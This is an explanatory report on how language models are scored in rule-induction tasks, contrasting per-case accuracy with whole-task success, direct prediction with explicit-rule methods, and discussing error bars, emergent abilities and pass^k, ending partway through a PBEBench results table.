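# Per-case accuracy and whole-task success in rule induction by language models

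## What is a model asked to do when it must find a rule from examples?

Rule induction means working out a general rule from examples. People do it when they learn a card game by watching a few hands. Language models do it when a prompt contains worked examples but doesn't state the rule behind them. In the standard test, researchers choose a rule, show the model some inputs with the outputs that the rule gives, and ask for the outputs of further inputs.

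Researchers can then score the model by the share of further inputs it answers correctly, or by the share of rules for which it answers every further input correctly. The first figure can be high while the second is zero on the same set of answers.

### A rule about lists

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, illustrate the task with lists of numbers. The hidden rule is "take the first item". Suppose that a model sees three pairs:

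| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| [2, 5, 9] | 2 |
| [1, 8, 4, 6] | 1 |
| [7, 3, 5] | 7 |

The first two pairs fit both "take the first item" and "take the smallest item", because both lists begin with their smallest number. The third pair rules out "take the smallest item", because the smallest number in [7, 3, 5] is 3 and the output is 7.

An *observed example* is an input-output pair that the model sees. A *hidden case* is another pair from the same rule, but the tester gives the model only the input. A *task* is one hidden rule together with its observed examples and hidden cases. A *consistent rule* gives the right output for every observed example, so "take the first item" is consistent here and "take the smallest item" is not.

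Other rules also fit the examples. A clumsy one takes the largest item if the first number is larger than the second, and the smallest otherwise. It gives the correct outputs for the three observed lists: 2, 1 and 7. The next table applies all three rules to five hidden cases.

| Hidden input | First item (the true rule) | Smallest item | The clumsy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 9, 6] | 4 | 4 | 4 |
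| [8, 2] | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| [3, 7, 5] | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| [6, 1, 9, 5] | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| [5, 7, 8] | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Take the smallest item" fails on one of the observed examples, yet it gives the right output in three of the five hidden cases. The clumsy rule is right in four. All three rules give the same output for [4, 9, 6], so a tester who looked only at that list could not tell them apart.

### Why the examples never settle the rule

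When several rules fit the same examples, the examples *underdetermine* the rule. Philosophers of science use the word more broadly, for evidence that is too weak to settle what one should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and so on.

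More examples help a model find a rule, but they never narrow the candidates to one. Changing the true rule's output for any single input that is not among the observed examples gives a different rule that fits them equally well. For instance, "Take the first item, except that [12, 30] gives 0" fits the three pairs above, and would keep fitting until an example included [12, 30] as its input. Because an exception could be made for any of infinitely many lists, there are infinitely many such rules. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) starts from the same point about computer programs, that infinitely many of them agree with any finite set of examples but diverge on unseen inputs.

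Further examples can eliminate particular rival rules. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes a test in which models must infer an altered arithmetic from examples. Some of its questions have the same correct answer in ordinary arithmetic, so a correct answer doesn't show which arithmetic the model used. With 512 examples in the prompt, 93.8% of those questions came with at least one example that contradicts ordinary arithmetic. For the other 6.2%, ordinary arithmetic was still consistent with all 512 examples.

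A model therefore needs something besides the examples to choose a rule, usually a preference for rules that are simple or familiar. Chan and Cotterell represent this preference as a prior, which gives each program a probability before any examples are seen. People seem to share strong preferences of this kind, at least for some rules. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) showed participants examples of a function that turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. Nearly all of them learned the rule, which is to repeat every item, within three examples. A test of rule induction relies on this sort of agreement because the designer marks answers against one intended rule and hopes that the examples are enough to suggest it.

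Sometimes the examples fit more than one rule, and the model finds one that fails on new cases. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network trained to write short text-editing programs from examples, and includes some of its failures. One task was to reformat international telephone numbers, for instance +44-118-909-3574 as 44.118.909.3574. All four examples had two-digit country codes, and the network's program extracted the country code by taking the first two digits. This rule fit all the examples and gave the right output for four of the six hidden numbers, but it turned +1 617 225 2121 into 16.617.225.2121 and cut the country code 386 to 38.

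### Two ways of answering

In *direct prediction*, a model receives the observed examples and one new input, and produces the output without writing down a rule. The tester asks about each hidden case separately, so five cases take five queries, and each answer is independent of the others. Devlin and colleagues built a second network that works this way, generating each output string character by character. Qiu and colleagues got direct predictions from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, by ordinary prompting.

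An *explicit-rule method* goes through a rule that somebody could read. The model writes the rule down, as a sentence or as a program, and the same rule then applies to every input. In the version that Qiu and colleagues used for lists, the steps are these:

1. GPT-4 proposes one or more rules in English.
2. A language model translates each rule into the programming language Python.
3. A computer runs each program on the observed examples, and the system keeps the rule that gets the most of them right.
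4. If that rule still fails on some observed examples, GPT-4 receives the failures (input, expected output, actual output) and proposes revised rules, for at most three rounds.
5. The computer runs the final program on every hidden input.

The program has no access to the observed examples when it runs on a hidden input, so it can use what the model found in them only if the rule includes it.

The check in step 3 is a large practical advantage. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, use it by sampling many programs and discarding all that fail to reproduce the observed outputs. Direct prediction cannot be checked this way because it produces no program to run. But it always gives an answer, while a search may find no program that fits, so their system looks for a consistent program first and falls back on direct prediction if it finds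 none. A program that passes the check can still fail on the hidden cases, as in the telephone number example.

The distinction is somewhat less clear for models that reason at length before they answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one can read such written reasoning as a program in natural language, and a model may well state a rule as it reasons. But if the model reasons afresh for each hidden input, it need not state the same rule each time, and its answers are still scored as direct predictions.

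### "Induction" has changed sides

The two methods have no settled names, and "induction" has been used for both. In 2017 Devlin and colleagues called direct prediction "program induction", on the idea that the network induces a program internally without writing it out. They called the explicit-rule method "program synthesis". In 2024 Li and colleagues called the explicit-rule method "induction" and direct prediction "transduction". *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a competition in solving grid puzzles, uses the terms the same way and treats "program synthesis" and "induction" as synonyms. Chan and Cotterell also use "program induction" to mean recovering an actual program.

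A reader who applies the 2017 sense to a recent paper will read every comparison between the methods backwards. To avoid this confusion, this report uses "direct prediction" and "explicit-rule method" from here on, whatever term a given paper uses.

### The two scores

Suppose that a task has n hidden cases. Write *a* for the fraction of them that the model answers correctly:

*a* = (hidden cases answered correctly) / n

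With T tasks in the test, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the fractions in each, the scores are:

**per-case accuracy** = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₜ) / T, where *a*ₜ belongs to the last task

**whole-task success** = (number of tasks with *a* = 1) / T

Qiu and colleagues call per-case accuracy "raw accuracy" and whole-task success "task accuracy". Devlin and colleagues call them "average-example accuracy" and "all-example accuracy", and use "generalization accuracy" without qualification to mean the latter. The telephone task above has *a* = 4/6, so it adds two thirds of a point to the sum used to compute per-case accuracy and nothing to whole-task success.

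Here are two imaginary models on four tasks with five hidden cases each.

| | Model A: correct | Model A: *a* | Model B: correct | Model B: *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Task 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Task 3 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Task 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| **Per-case accuracy** | | **80%** | | **80%** |
| **Whole-task success** | | **75%** | | **0%** |

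Each model answers 16 of the 20 hidden cases correctly. Model A's four mistakes all fall in one task, while Model B makes one mistake in every task, which accounts for the whole 75-point gap in whole-task success. Whole-task success can also change more than per-case accuracy when a single answer changes. If Model B corrected one answer, its per-case accuracy would rise from 80% to 85% and its whole-task success from 0% to 25%.

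Two scoring details matter when comparing published figures. An output normally has to be exactly correct, so a string with one wrong character counts as wrong under either score. Per-case accuracy, as defined here, is averaged within each task and then across tasks. If every task has the same number of hidden cases, this equals the share of all hidden cases that the model gets right. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, a model that gets the only hidden case of one task right and all three of another wrong has a per-case accuracy of 50%, although it got one case in four right.

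### Where such tasks occur

Rule induction is used commercially in spreadsheets. In Microsoft Excel, the user types a few output cells and the FlashFill feature fills in the rest to match. It has many millions of users, according to *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024). Devlin and colleagues tested their networks on 205 tasks from real Excel spreadsheets. List functions, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another, come from the study of human learning. Rule and colleagues favour them because they vary widely in difficulty and the same problems suit people and machines. An easy rule is to repeat every item. About half of their participants never found the rule that returns the third, second and first items, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh items.

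Grid puzzles use coloured squares instead of lists. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Its grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every hidden output grid is exactly right. The original rules allowed three tries at each hidden grid, and the current rules allow two. Many of these puzzles have only one hidden case, so per-case accuracy and whole-task success are the same for them. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of the puzzles tested on people had one hidden case and 29% had two. The paper calls a solution "partially correct" if it got at least one case right.

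The last setting is reverse engineering, where someone can run a program but not read it and wants to recover what it does. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) imitates this with 1,114 Python functions. The model starts with ten examples and may request the outputs for inputs it chooses, up to a total of 30 examples in the main experiment.

| Setting | Observed examples per task | Hidden cases per task |
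|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet columns, Devlin and colleagues | 4 | 6 |
| List functions, Qiu and colleagues | 8 | 8 |
| Grid puzzles, Chollet and colleagues | typically 2 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Python functions, Wei and colleagues | 10, rising to at most 30 | not fixed in advance |

For the Python functions, a testing tool searches for inputs on which the model's program and the original differ, so there is no fixed list of hidden cases. A function counts as recovered only if the tool finds no such input for the model's final program. The benchmark's main figure is the share of functions recovered, a form of whole-task success, with no accompanying per-case accuracy.

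## How far apart can per-case accuracy and whole-task success be?

In the example above, Model B had a per-case accuracy of 80% and a whole-task success of zero. Simple counting sets limits on how large such a gap can get. Let *a* now stand for per-case accuracy over a whole test, *S* for whole-task success, and *n* for the number of hidden cases, which is the same in every task. Then, for any model and any set of rules:

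**max(0, 1 − n(1 − a)) ≤ S ≤ a**

### Where the limits come from

Whole-task success cannot exceed per-case accuracy because a solved task adds 1 to the totals behind both scores, while an unsolved task adds nothing to whole-task success but can add to per-case accuracy. The two scores are equal only if the model gets every case wrong in every task it fails. Model A came close, with 80% per-case accuracy and 75% whole-task success. The 5-point difference comes from the one case it got right in its failed task.

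The lower limit holds because each wrong answer can cause at most one task to fail. A test with T tasks has nT hidden cases, so the model gives nT(1 − a) wrong answers and fails at most that many tasks, or a share of n(1 − a). Whole-task success is therefore at least 1 − n(1 − a), and it equals this limit when no two wrong answers fall in the same task. When a is 1 − 1/n or less, there are at least as many wrong answers as tasks and the limit is zero. Model B was exactly at that limit. With eight hidden cases per task, a model could answer 87.5% of the cases correctly and solve no tasks.

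When a reader knows only whole-task success, the same reasoning shows that per-case accuracy must lie between S and 1 − (1 − S)/n. If a model solves 40% of tasks with six hidden cases each, its per-case accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

### If errors are independent

Suppose that every case has the same chance *a* of a correct answer, and that success on one case is no guide to success on another. The chance of getting all n cases right is then *a* multiplied by itself n times:

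**S = aⁿ**

The next table sets this figure between the two limits for a model with a per-case accuracy of 0.9.

| Hidden cases per task | Lowest possible S | S with independent errors | Highest possible S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

So a model that gets 90% of cases right would solve about half of the tasks with six hidden cases and about a third of those with ten. It would need to get 93% of cases right to solve half of the ten-case tasks.

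Whole-task success can fall below aⁿ. Suppose each task has a hard case that the model gets right with probability 0.6 and an easy one that it always gets right. Its average per-case accuracy is 0.8, but its chance of getting both right is 0.6, which is less than 0.8² = 0.64. Model B fell further below aⁿ, solving none of its tasks when independent errors would have left it with about a third solved (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

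### If some tasks are easier than others

Independence between hidden cases is a poor assumption for rule induction, since all the hidden cases of a task depend on the same rule. A model will probably get all of them right if it has found the rule, and several wrong if it has misread it.

A simple way to allow for this is to give each task its own per-case success chance *p*. Cases within a task are still independent, so the chance of solving that task is pⁿ, and whole-task success is the average of pⁿ over all tasks. For an explicit-rule method, *p* is the share of the tester's possible inputs on which the model's program gives the same output as the true rule.

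The *within-task correlation*, written ρ, measures how strongly success on one hidden case goes with success on the others in its task. In this model it depends on how much *p* varies:

**ρ = (variance of p) / (a(1 − a))**

It is 0 if every task has the same *p*, in which case S = aⁿ. It is 1 if *p* is always either 0 or 1, meaning the model gets each task entirely right or entirely wrong, in which case S = a.

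To get a figure for anything in between, one has to assume a shape for the spread of *p*. A common choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and the correlation it produces is 1/(α + β + 1). For a mean of 0.65 and a correlation of 0.5, the parameters are α = 0.65 and β = 0.35. This curve is high at both ends and low in the middle, so most tasks are either nearly hopeless for the model or nearly certain. With eight hidden cases, whole-task success is a product of eight fractions:

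**S = (0.65/1) × (1.65/2) × (2.65/3) × … × (7.65/8) ≈ 0.34**

The chance of getting the next case right after getting all the earlier ones right is 65% for the first case, 82.5% for the second and 95.6% for the eighth. It rises because each correct answer makes it more likely that the task is one the model can do. If the cases were independent, the chance would stay at 65% and the model would solve 0.65⁸, or about 3%, of the tasks.

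| Within-task correlation | Whole-task success (a = 0.65, n = 8) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 |

These figures depend on the beta distribution as well as on the correlation. A model that always succeeds on 48% of tasks and has a 0.325 chance of success per case on the rest has the same per-case accuracy (0.65) and correlation (0.5) as before, but it solves 48% of the tasks. A model that always fails on 21% of tasks and has a 0.825 chance per case on the others also has the same accuracy and correlation, but it solves only 17%. Some evidence suggests that the choice of distribution matters in practice. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which models how success rates vary across problems, cites earlier work that found the standard beta distribution too rigid for such data and used a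 version with a third parameter.

### What the comparison can diagnose

A reader who knows both scores and the number of hidden cases per task can compare *S* with *a* and with aⁿ. If *S* is close to *a*, the model tends to get either all of a task's cases right or all of them wrong. If *S* is close to aⁿ, its errors are scattered over the tasks as if by chance. If *S* is well below aⁿ, the model makes errors in nearly every task, perhaps because the tester included in each one a kind of input that the model tends to get wrong. A count of correct answers for each task would be more informative than the two averages, but few papers print one.

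The comparison doesn't show why a model does better on some tasks than on others. The model may have found the rule in the tasks where it does better, or those tasks may be easier to answer without the rule.

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the maintenance of industrial equipment such as chillers and boilers. They generated thousands of multiple-choice questions from 118 expert-written rules, each of which links a set of sensor conditions to suitable repairs or inspections. The model reads the conditions that have triggered a rule and picks the right action. The results bear on rule induction only by analogy, because the model applies a given rule instead of inferring one from examples. But the benchmark also has many cases for each rule, about 45 on average.

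If a model had the same 75% chance of answering each question correctly, its accuracy would still vary from rule to rule by luck, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. De Silva and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 0.222. A typical model's accuracy was at most 10% or at least 90% on 18.8% of the rules. But accuracy was exactly 0% or 100% in only 7.3% of the pairings of a model with a rule, so models usually got some of a rule's questions right and others wrong.

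The paper interprets the spread as a sign that models recognise the general shape of a rule without evaluating its conditions. The spread alone is weak evidence for this. About ten times as many rules have an accuracy of 90% or more as in a simulation where all the rules are equally hard. This shows that the rules differ in difficulty, but any ordinary cause of that difference would also produce an excess. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence for the paper's interpretation. The researchers reversed comparisons in the conditions, changing "greater than" to "less than", so that the original action no longer followed. The model with the best overall score still chose the original action 63% of the time.

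### Why error bars should count tasks

Correlation within tasks also makes a score less reliable. Eight answers about one rule carry less information than eight answers about eight different rules, because a few answers about a rule partly predict the rest. An error bar that treats all the answers as independent will be too narrow.

Survey statisticians have long had the same problem with people from the same household or village. Their correction, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model tests, is the *design effect*:

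**design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)**

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. Suppose a test has 250 tasks with eight hidden cases each, a per-case accuracy of 65% and a within-task correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 4.5, so the 2,000 answers are as informative as about 444 independent ones. The standard error is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 from the naive formula. Adding tasks would reduce it considerably, but adding cases per task would barely help, since even an unlimited number would leave it at 2.1 points.

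An analyst doesn't need to know ρ beforehand and can instead compute the fraction correct for each task and treat those 250 fractions as the data. Whole-task success already has one result per task, so it needs no such correction, but its error bar is wider. In the example, its standard error is 3.0 points at a success rate of 34%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula, the *clustered standard error*, which adds the correlations between all pairs of questions in a group to the ordinary error. In results from Anthropic's models, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one for DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test with the same problems in several languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test. The correction varies so much that researchers have to compute it each time.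 Miller adds that repeated answers to one question aren't independent either, so asking every question ten times does not multiply the sample by ten.

The correction changes a conclusion about DiagnosticIQ's two best models, which differ by a small margin. Treating all 5,180 questions of the main type as independent gives a p-value of 0.15, meaning a gap at least this large would occur 15% of the time if the models were equally good. Comparing the models rule by rule gives 0.51. Error bars computed over rules were 3.2 times as wide as those computed over questions. The paper also reports a within-rule correlation of 0.896, which would make the questions equivalent to only about 130 independent ones, but this figure does not fit the paper's other results. A correlation that high requires a standard deviation of about 0.41 between rules. The observed 0.222 implies a correlation of about 0.24,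 which agrees well with the factor of 3.2 and makes the questions equivalent to between 450 and 500 independent ones.

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that estimates error by repeatedly drawing whole groups of questions at random, instead of single questions. With few tasks, however, the usual corrections are unreliable. *GYROval* gives the customary minimum as about 50 groups and notes that clustered errors tend to be too small below that. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard formulas for anything under a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, it recommends a Bayesian calculation that gives each task its own chance of success, much as in the beta example above.

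### Do all-or-nothing scores create sudden jumps?

The formula aⁿ is also central to a dispute about how language models improve with size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described *emergent abilities*, which are absent in small models and present in larger ones. The score stays near chance over a range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict them by testing smaller models.

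Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. A model writes its answer in *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If each of *L* tokens is right with probability *p*, and the answer counts only when all are right, the score is about *p* to the power *L*. For a five-digit answer, as *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the tokens are not really independent, but argue that the approximation reproduces the published curves well enough.

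They tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, the jump became a smooth improvement. With larger test sets, they found that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance, and that it fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

Another of their experiments used a measure very close to whole-task success. They trained image classifiers of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy on single images rose gradually with size. When they gave credit only if a classifier got all K images in a set right, performance appeared to jump, though the classifiers hadn't changed. Independence was a fair assumption here because the images in a set had no rule in common.

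Some replies accept the arithmetic but argue that the jumps are still real. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle, which is what counts, rises sharply. Many real tasks are chains of steps that must all succeed, so the sharp curve describes something that matters to the user. Jason Wei makes a similar point about sums in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary.

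Scores that give partial credit have also been criticized. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on a word-unscrambling test, counting token corrections barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with getting the word right. A score that improves smoothly is of little use if it doesn't measure the ability being tested. Per-case accuracy in rule induction is less open to this objection, since each hidden case has a definite right answer.

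There is also evidence that some jumps remain when the score is changed. The 2022 paper had already shown three tasks on which performance rose abruptly under every available measure, including ones that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training. Performance stayed at chance until the models' general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved. The same turning point appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct choice, which varies continuously. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), concluded that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

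That seems right on the evidence, and Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for it, saying explicitly that they were not denying that language models could have emergent abilities. Their more practical lesson has held up well. Wei had objected that nobody had shown how to predict an all-or-nothing score from a smooth one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports progress, citing a 2025 study in which smooth scores made results on five well-known benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target model's computing power.

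The higher the within-task correlation, the less the argument applies to rule induction. Suppose that per-case accuracy rises 15 points, from 80% to 95%, on tasks with eight hidden cases. If errors are independent, whole-task success rises 49 points, from 17% to 66%. With a correlation of 0.5 and the beta distribution, it rises 31 points, from 56% to 87%. With a correlation of 1, any jump in whole-task success is an equal jump in per-case accuracy.

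### All cases right, and right every time

Whole-task success resembles *pass^k*, another strict score that has become common in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which is the chance that a model succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. Two attempts can end differently because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The older *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits problems where someone can check the results and keep the good one. In work such as customer service, every attempt affects somebody, so pass^k is a better fit.

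To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task more than k times, takes every group of k runs, and finds the share of groups in which all the runs succeeded. For instance, if eight of ten runs succeed, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.62 for that task. The tester then averages these shares over all tasks.

The same calculation applies to repeated runs as to hidden cases. On simulated requests from shop customers, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts and in all eight attempts on about 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. As with hidden cases, it was higher because the tasks varied in difficulty, and the model could do some of them nearly every time. Stronger models are still inconsistent. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that scores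 fell by a factor of two to three when it required success in all three attempts instead of at least one.

Still, whole-task success measures whether the model's answers are correct across the range of inputs the rule covers, while pass^k measures whether the model does the same thing again on a fixed task. With an explicit-rule method, results can be perfectly repeatable even when the rule is wrong. The program for reformatting telephone numbers would give the same output for the same number every time it ran, but it never solved the task.

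With direct prediction, any answer can be wrong by chance, so even a model that has worked out the rule can fail tasks. If it gets 2% of cases wrong this way, it gets all eight hidden cases right in about 85% of tasks, and does so on three passes in a row in about 62%.

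## How large is the gap in experiments, and does writing out a rule close it?

Devlin and colleagues measured both per-case accuracy and whole-task success in 2017 on their 205 spreadsheet tasks, with six hidden cases each. Their program-writing and direct-prediction networks had nearly identical designs and learned from the same artificial data, made by running random programs on random strings.

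| Hidden cases right | Direct prediction | Program writing |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 53% | 81% |
| One to five | 33% | under 10% |
| None | 14% | over 9% |

These figures put direct prediction's per-case accuracy between 58.5% and 80.5%. The low end assumes the network got one case right in every partly correct task (53 + 33 × 1/6), and the high end assumes it got five right (53 + 33 × 5/6). The same calculation gives 81% to 89% for program writing. Devlin and colleagues also found program writing about 10 points ahead on per-case accuracy, which narrows the range for direct prediction to roughly 71% to 79%.

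Program writing led direct prediction by 28 points on whole tasks but by only about 10 on single cases. Direct prediction's per-case accuracy was 18 to 26 points higher than its whole-task success rate, while for program writing the gap was at most 8 points. Direct prediction's mistakes still clustered in some tasks. If they had been independent, a per-case accuracy of 80.5% would have left only 27% of the tasks solved, about half the actual figure.

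Most of program writing's lead on whole tasks came from checking candidate programs against the observed examples. When the network wrote only its single most probable program, it solved about as many tasks as direct prediction did. It pulled ahead when it wrote 100 candidates and the system kept the most probable one that fit the examples. Direct prediction gained nothing from considering more candidates, because the system had no way to test them. Writing a program also made the network get most tasks entirely right or entirely wrong, even without checking. Fewer than 10% of the tasks were partly correct, whether it wrote one candidate or 100.

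### Hypothesis refinement with GPT-4

Qiu and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023 with GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. In their explicit-rule method, *iterative hypothesis refinement*, GPT-4 proposes rules, a computer tests them on the observed examples, and GPT-4 revises the best one. The full version allows three rounds of five rules each, so GPT-4 proposes at most 15 rules per task.

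In one list task, GPT-4 first proposed removing the number 2 from the list, then revised the rule to removing 6 if the list contains a 6 and removing 2 otherwise. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to add exceptions to its first rule instead of starting again, so it failed when the first rule was entirely wrong.

They used four datasets, which differ in the kind of rule and in the number of hidden cases.

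| Dataset | What the rule determines | Form of the written rule | Tasks | Observed examples | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | Which objects set off a machine | A verdict on each object | 100 | 6 | 4 |
| MiniSCAN | How commands in invented words translate into colour names | A grammar | 100 | 14 | 10 |
| List Functions | How one list of numbers becomes another | English, then Python | 250 | 8 | 8 |
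| MiniARC | How one 5-by-5 grid becomes another | English, then Python | 130 | 3 | 3 |

The next table gives GPT-4's results with direct prediction and with the full version of refinement. The last column shows what whole-task success would be if errors were independent.

| Dataset | Method | Per-case accuracy | Whole-task success | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | Direct prediction | 64.0% | 28.0% | 16.8% |
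| ACRE | Refinement | 82.5% | 59.0% | 46.3% |
| MiniSCAN | Direct prediction | 61.7% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| MiniSCAN | Refinement | 93.3% | 85.0% | 50.0% |
| List Functions | Direct prediction | 65.1% | 39.6% | 3.2% |
| List Functions | Refinement | 71.2% | 61.2% | 6.6% |
| MiniARC | Direct prediction | 33.1% | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| MiniARC | Refinement | 18.7% | 14.6% | 0.7% |

Refinement narrowed the gap between the two scores on every dataset. The gap ranged from 19 to 62 points for direct prediction and from 4 to 24 points for refinement.

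The gap is largest on MiniSCAN, where GPT-4 translated 61.7% of the commands correctly by direct prediction but never got all ten right in a task. Independent errors would produce about the same result, roughly one success in 100 tasks. If GPT-4 had worked out the whole grammar in even a tenth of the tasks and applied it without mistakes, it would have gotten all ten commands right in about ten tasks.

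However, the 100 MiniSCAN tasks differ only in their invented words, because Qiu and colleagues built them all from one set of examples from an earlier study. Every task therefore has the same grammar and probably the same difficult commands. If GPT-4 always mistranslated just one of those commands, whole-task success would be zero. The 0% and the 85% both come from a single grammar, and the contrast might have been smaller with a different one.

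On List Functions, whose 250 rules do differ, direct prediction solved about twelve times as many tasks as we would expect if errors were independent. Under the beta distribution from the previous section, this corresponds to a within-task correlation of just under 0.6. With direct prediction, GPT-4 handled some list rules almost perfectly and did badly on others. In the tasks it failed, it still got an average of 42% of the hidden cases right, compared with 26% for refinement.

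### How much comes from checking

Qiu and colleagues also ran reduced versions of their method, which help to separate the effect of writing a rule from the effect of checking it. In the simplest version GPT-4 wrote one rule and could not revise it. These are the results for List Functions:

| Method | Per-case accuracy | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 65.1% | 39.6% |
| Direct prediction, majority vote of five answers | 65.0% | 38.0% |
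| One rule, no revision | 51.6% | 42.4% |
| Best of five rules, no revision | 62.4% | 52.4% |
| One rule per round, up to three rounds | 61.7% | 52.8% |
| Five rules per round, up to three rounds | 71.2% | 61.2% |

A single unchecked rule got far fewer cases right than direct prediction but solved slightly more tasks. The gap between per-case accuracy and whole-task success narrowed mainly because the rule got fewer cases right in tasks it didn't fully solve. Choosing among several rules and revising them then raised both scores. Extra attempts alone were not enough, since a majority vote over five direct answers did no better than one answer.

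This agrees with what Devlin and colleagues found with a very different kind of model. But the pattern doesn't hold on every dataset. Even one unchecked rule beat direct prediction on both scores on ACRE and MiniSCAN, but did worse on both on MiniARC.

Checking against the observed examples can also mislead. On MiniSCAN, refinement solved 95% of tasks with one candidate rule per round and 85% with five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that selecting among more candidates may have favoured grammars that fit the observed examples but generalised less well.

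Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely equal, because refinement uses a computer to run its rules and direct prediction doesn't. Much of the gain disappears if GPT-4 has to apply its own rules. Cost is a smaller concern. Refinement was cheaper on MiniSCAN, at 4.5 cents per task against 7.9 for direct prediction, because one grammar covered ten hidden cases. It cost somewhat more than direct prediction on List Functions and nearly six times as much on MiniARC.

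### Why one rule tends to succeed or fail as a whole

When a model predicts each answer directly, it can make a mistake on any hidden case, or get that case right in a way that would not work for the others. A written rule removes both possibilities because the computer applies the same rule to every input. If the rule is right, every answer is correct and the task is solved. If it is wrong, the answers are correct only for the cases where it agrees with the true rule.

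Checking rules against the observed examples eliminates most of those that would be right about half the time. If the observed examples are as varied as the hidden cases, a rule that agrees with the true one on half of all inputs has a 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, chance of fitting all eight observed examples. A rule that agrees on 90% of inputs has a 43% chance. So the rules that pass are mostly either right or nearly right.

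Systems differ in what they do when no proposed rule passes. The refinement method uses its best rule, which may still earn partial credit.

A written rule can also receive a lot of partial credit if it consists of separate parts. In ACRE the rule is a list of verdicts, one for each object, so a wrong verdict causes errors only in the hidden cases where that object matters. This probably explains why refinement left a gap of 23.5 points on ACRE. Under the beta model, the within-task correlation there was about 0.2 for direct prediction and only about 0.26 for refinement, while on List Functions it rose from just under 0.6 to about 0.8.

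Newer models show the same effect on a test with longer rules. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) asks models to write a program, made of find-and-replace steps in sequence, that turns one set of strings into another. The task imitates historical linguistics, where researchers explain modern words by an ordered series of sound changes. The main measure is the share of tasks in which the program gets every string right. A second measure, edit similarity, gives partial credit for how far the program moves the strings toward the correct outputs, with a score of zero if it changes nothing.

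| Model | Tasks solved | Edit similarity | Average program size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 76.5% | 10.6 |
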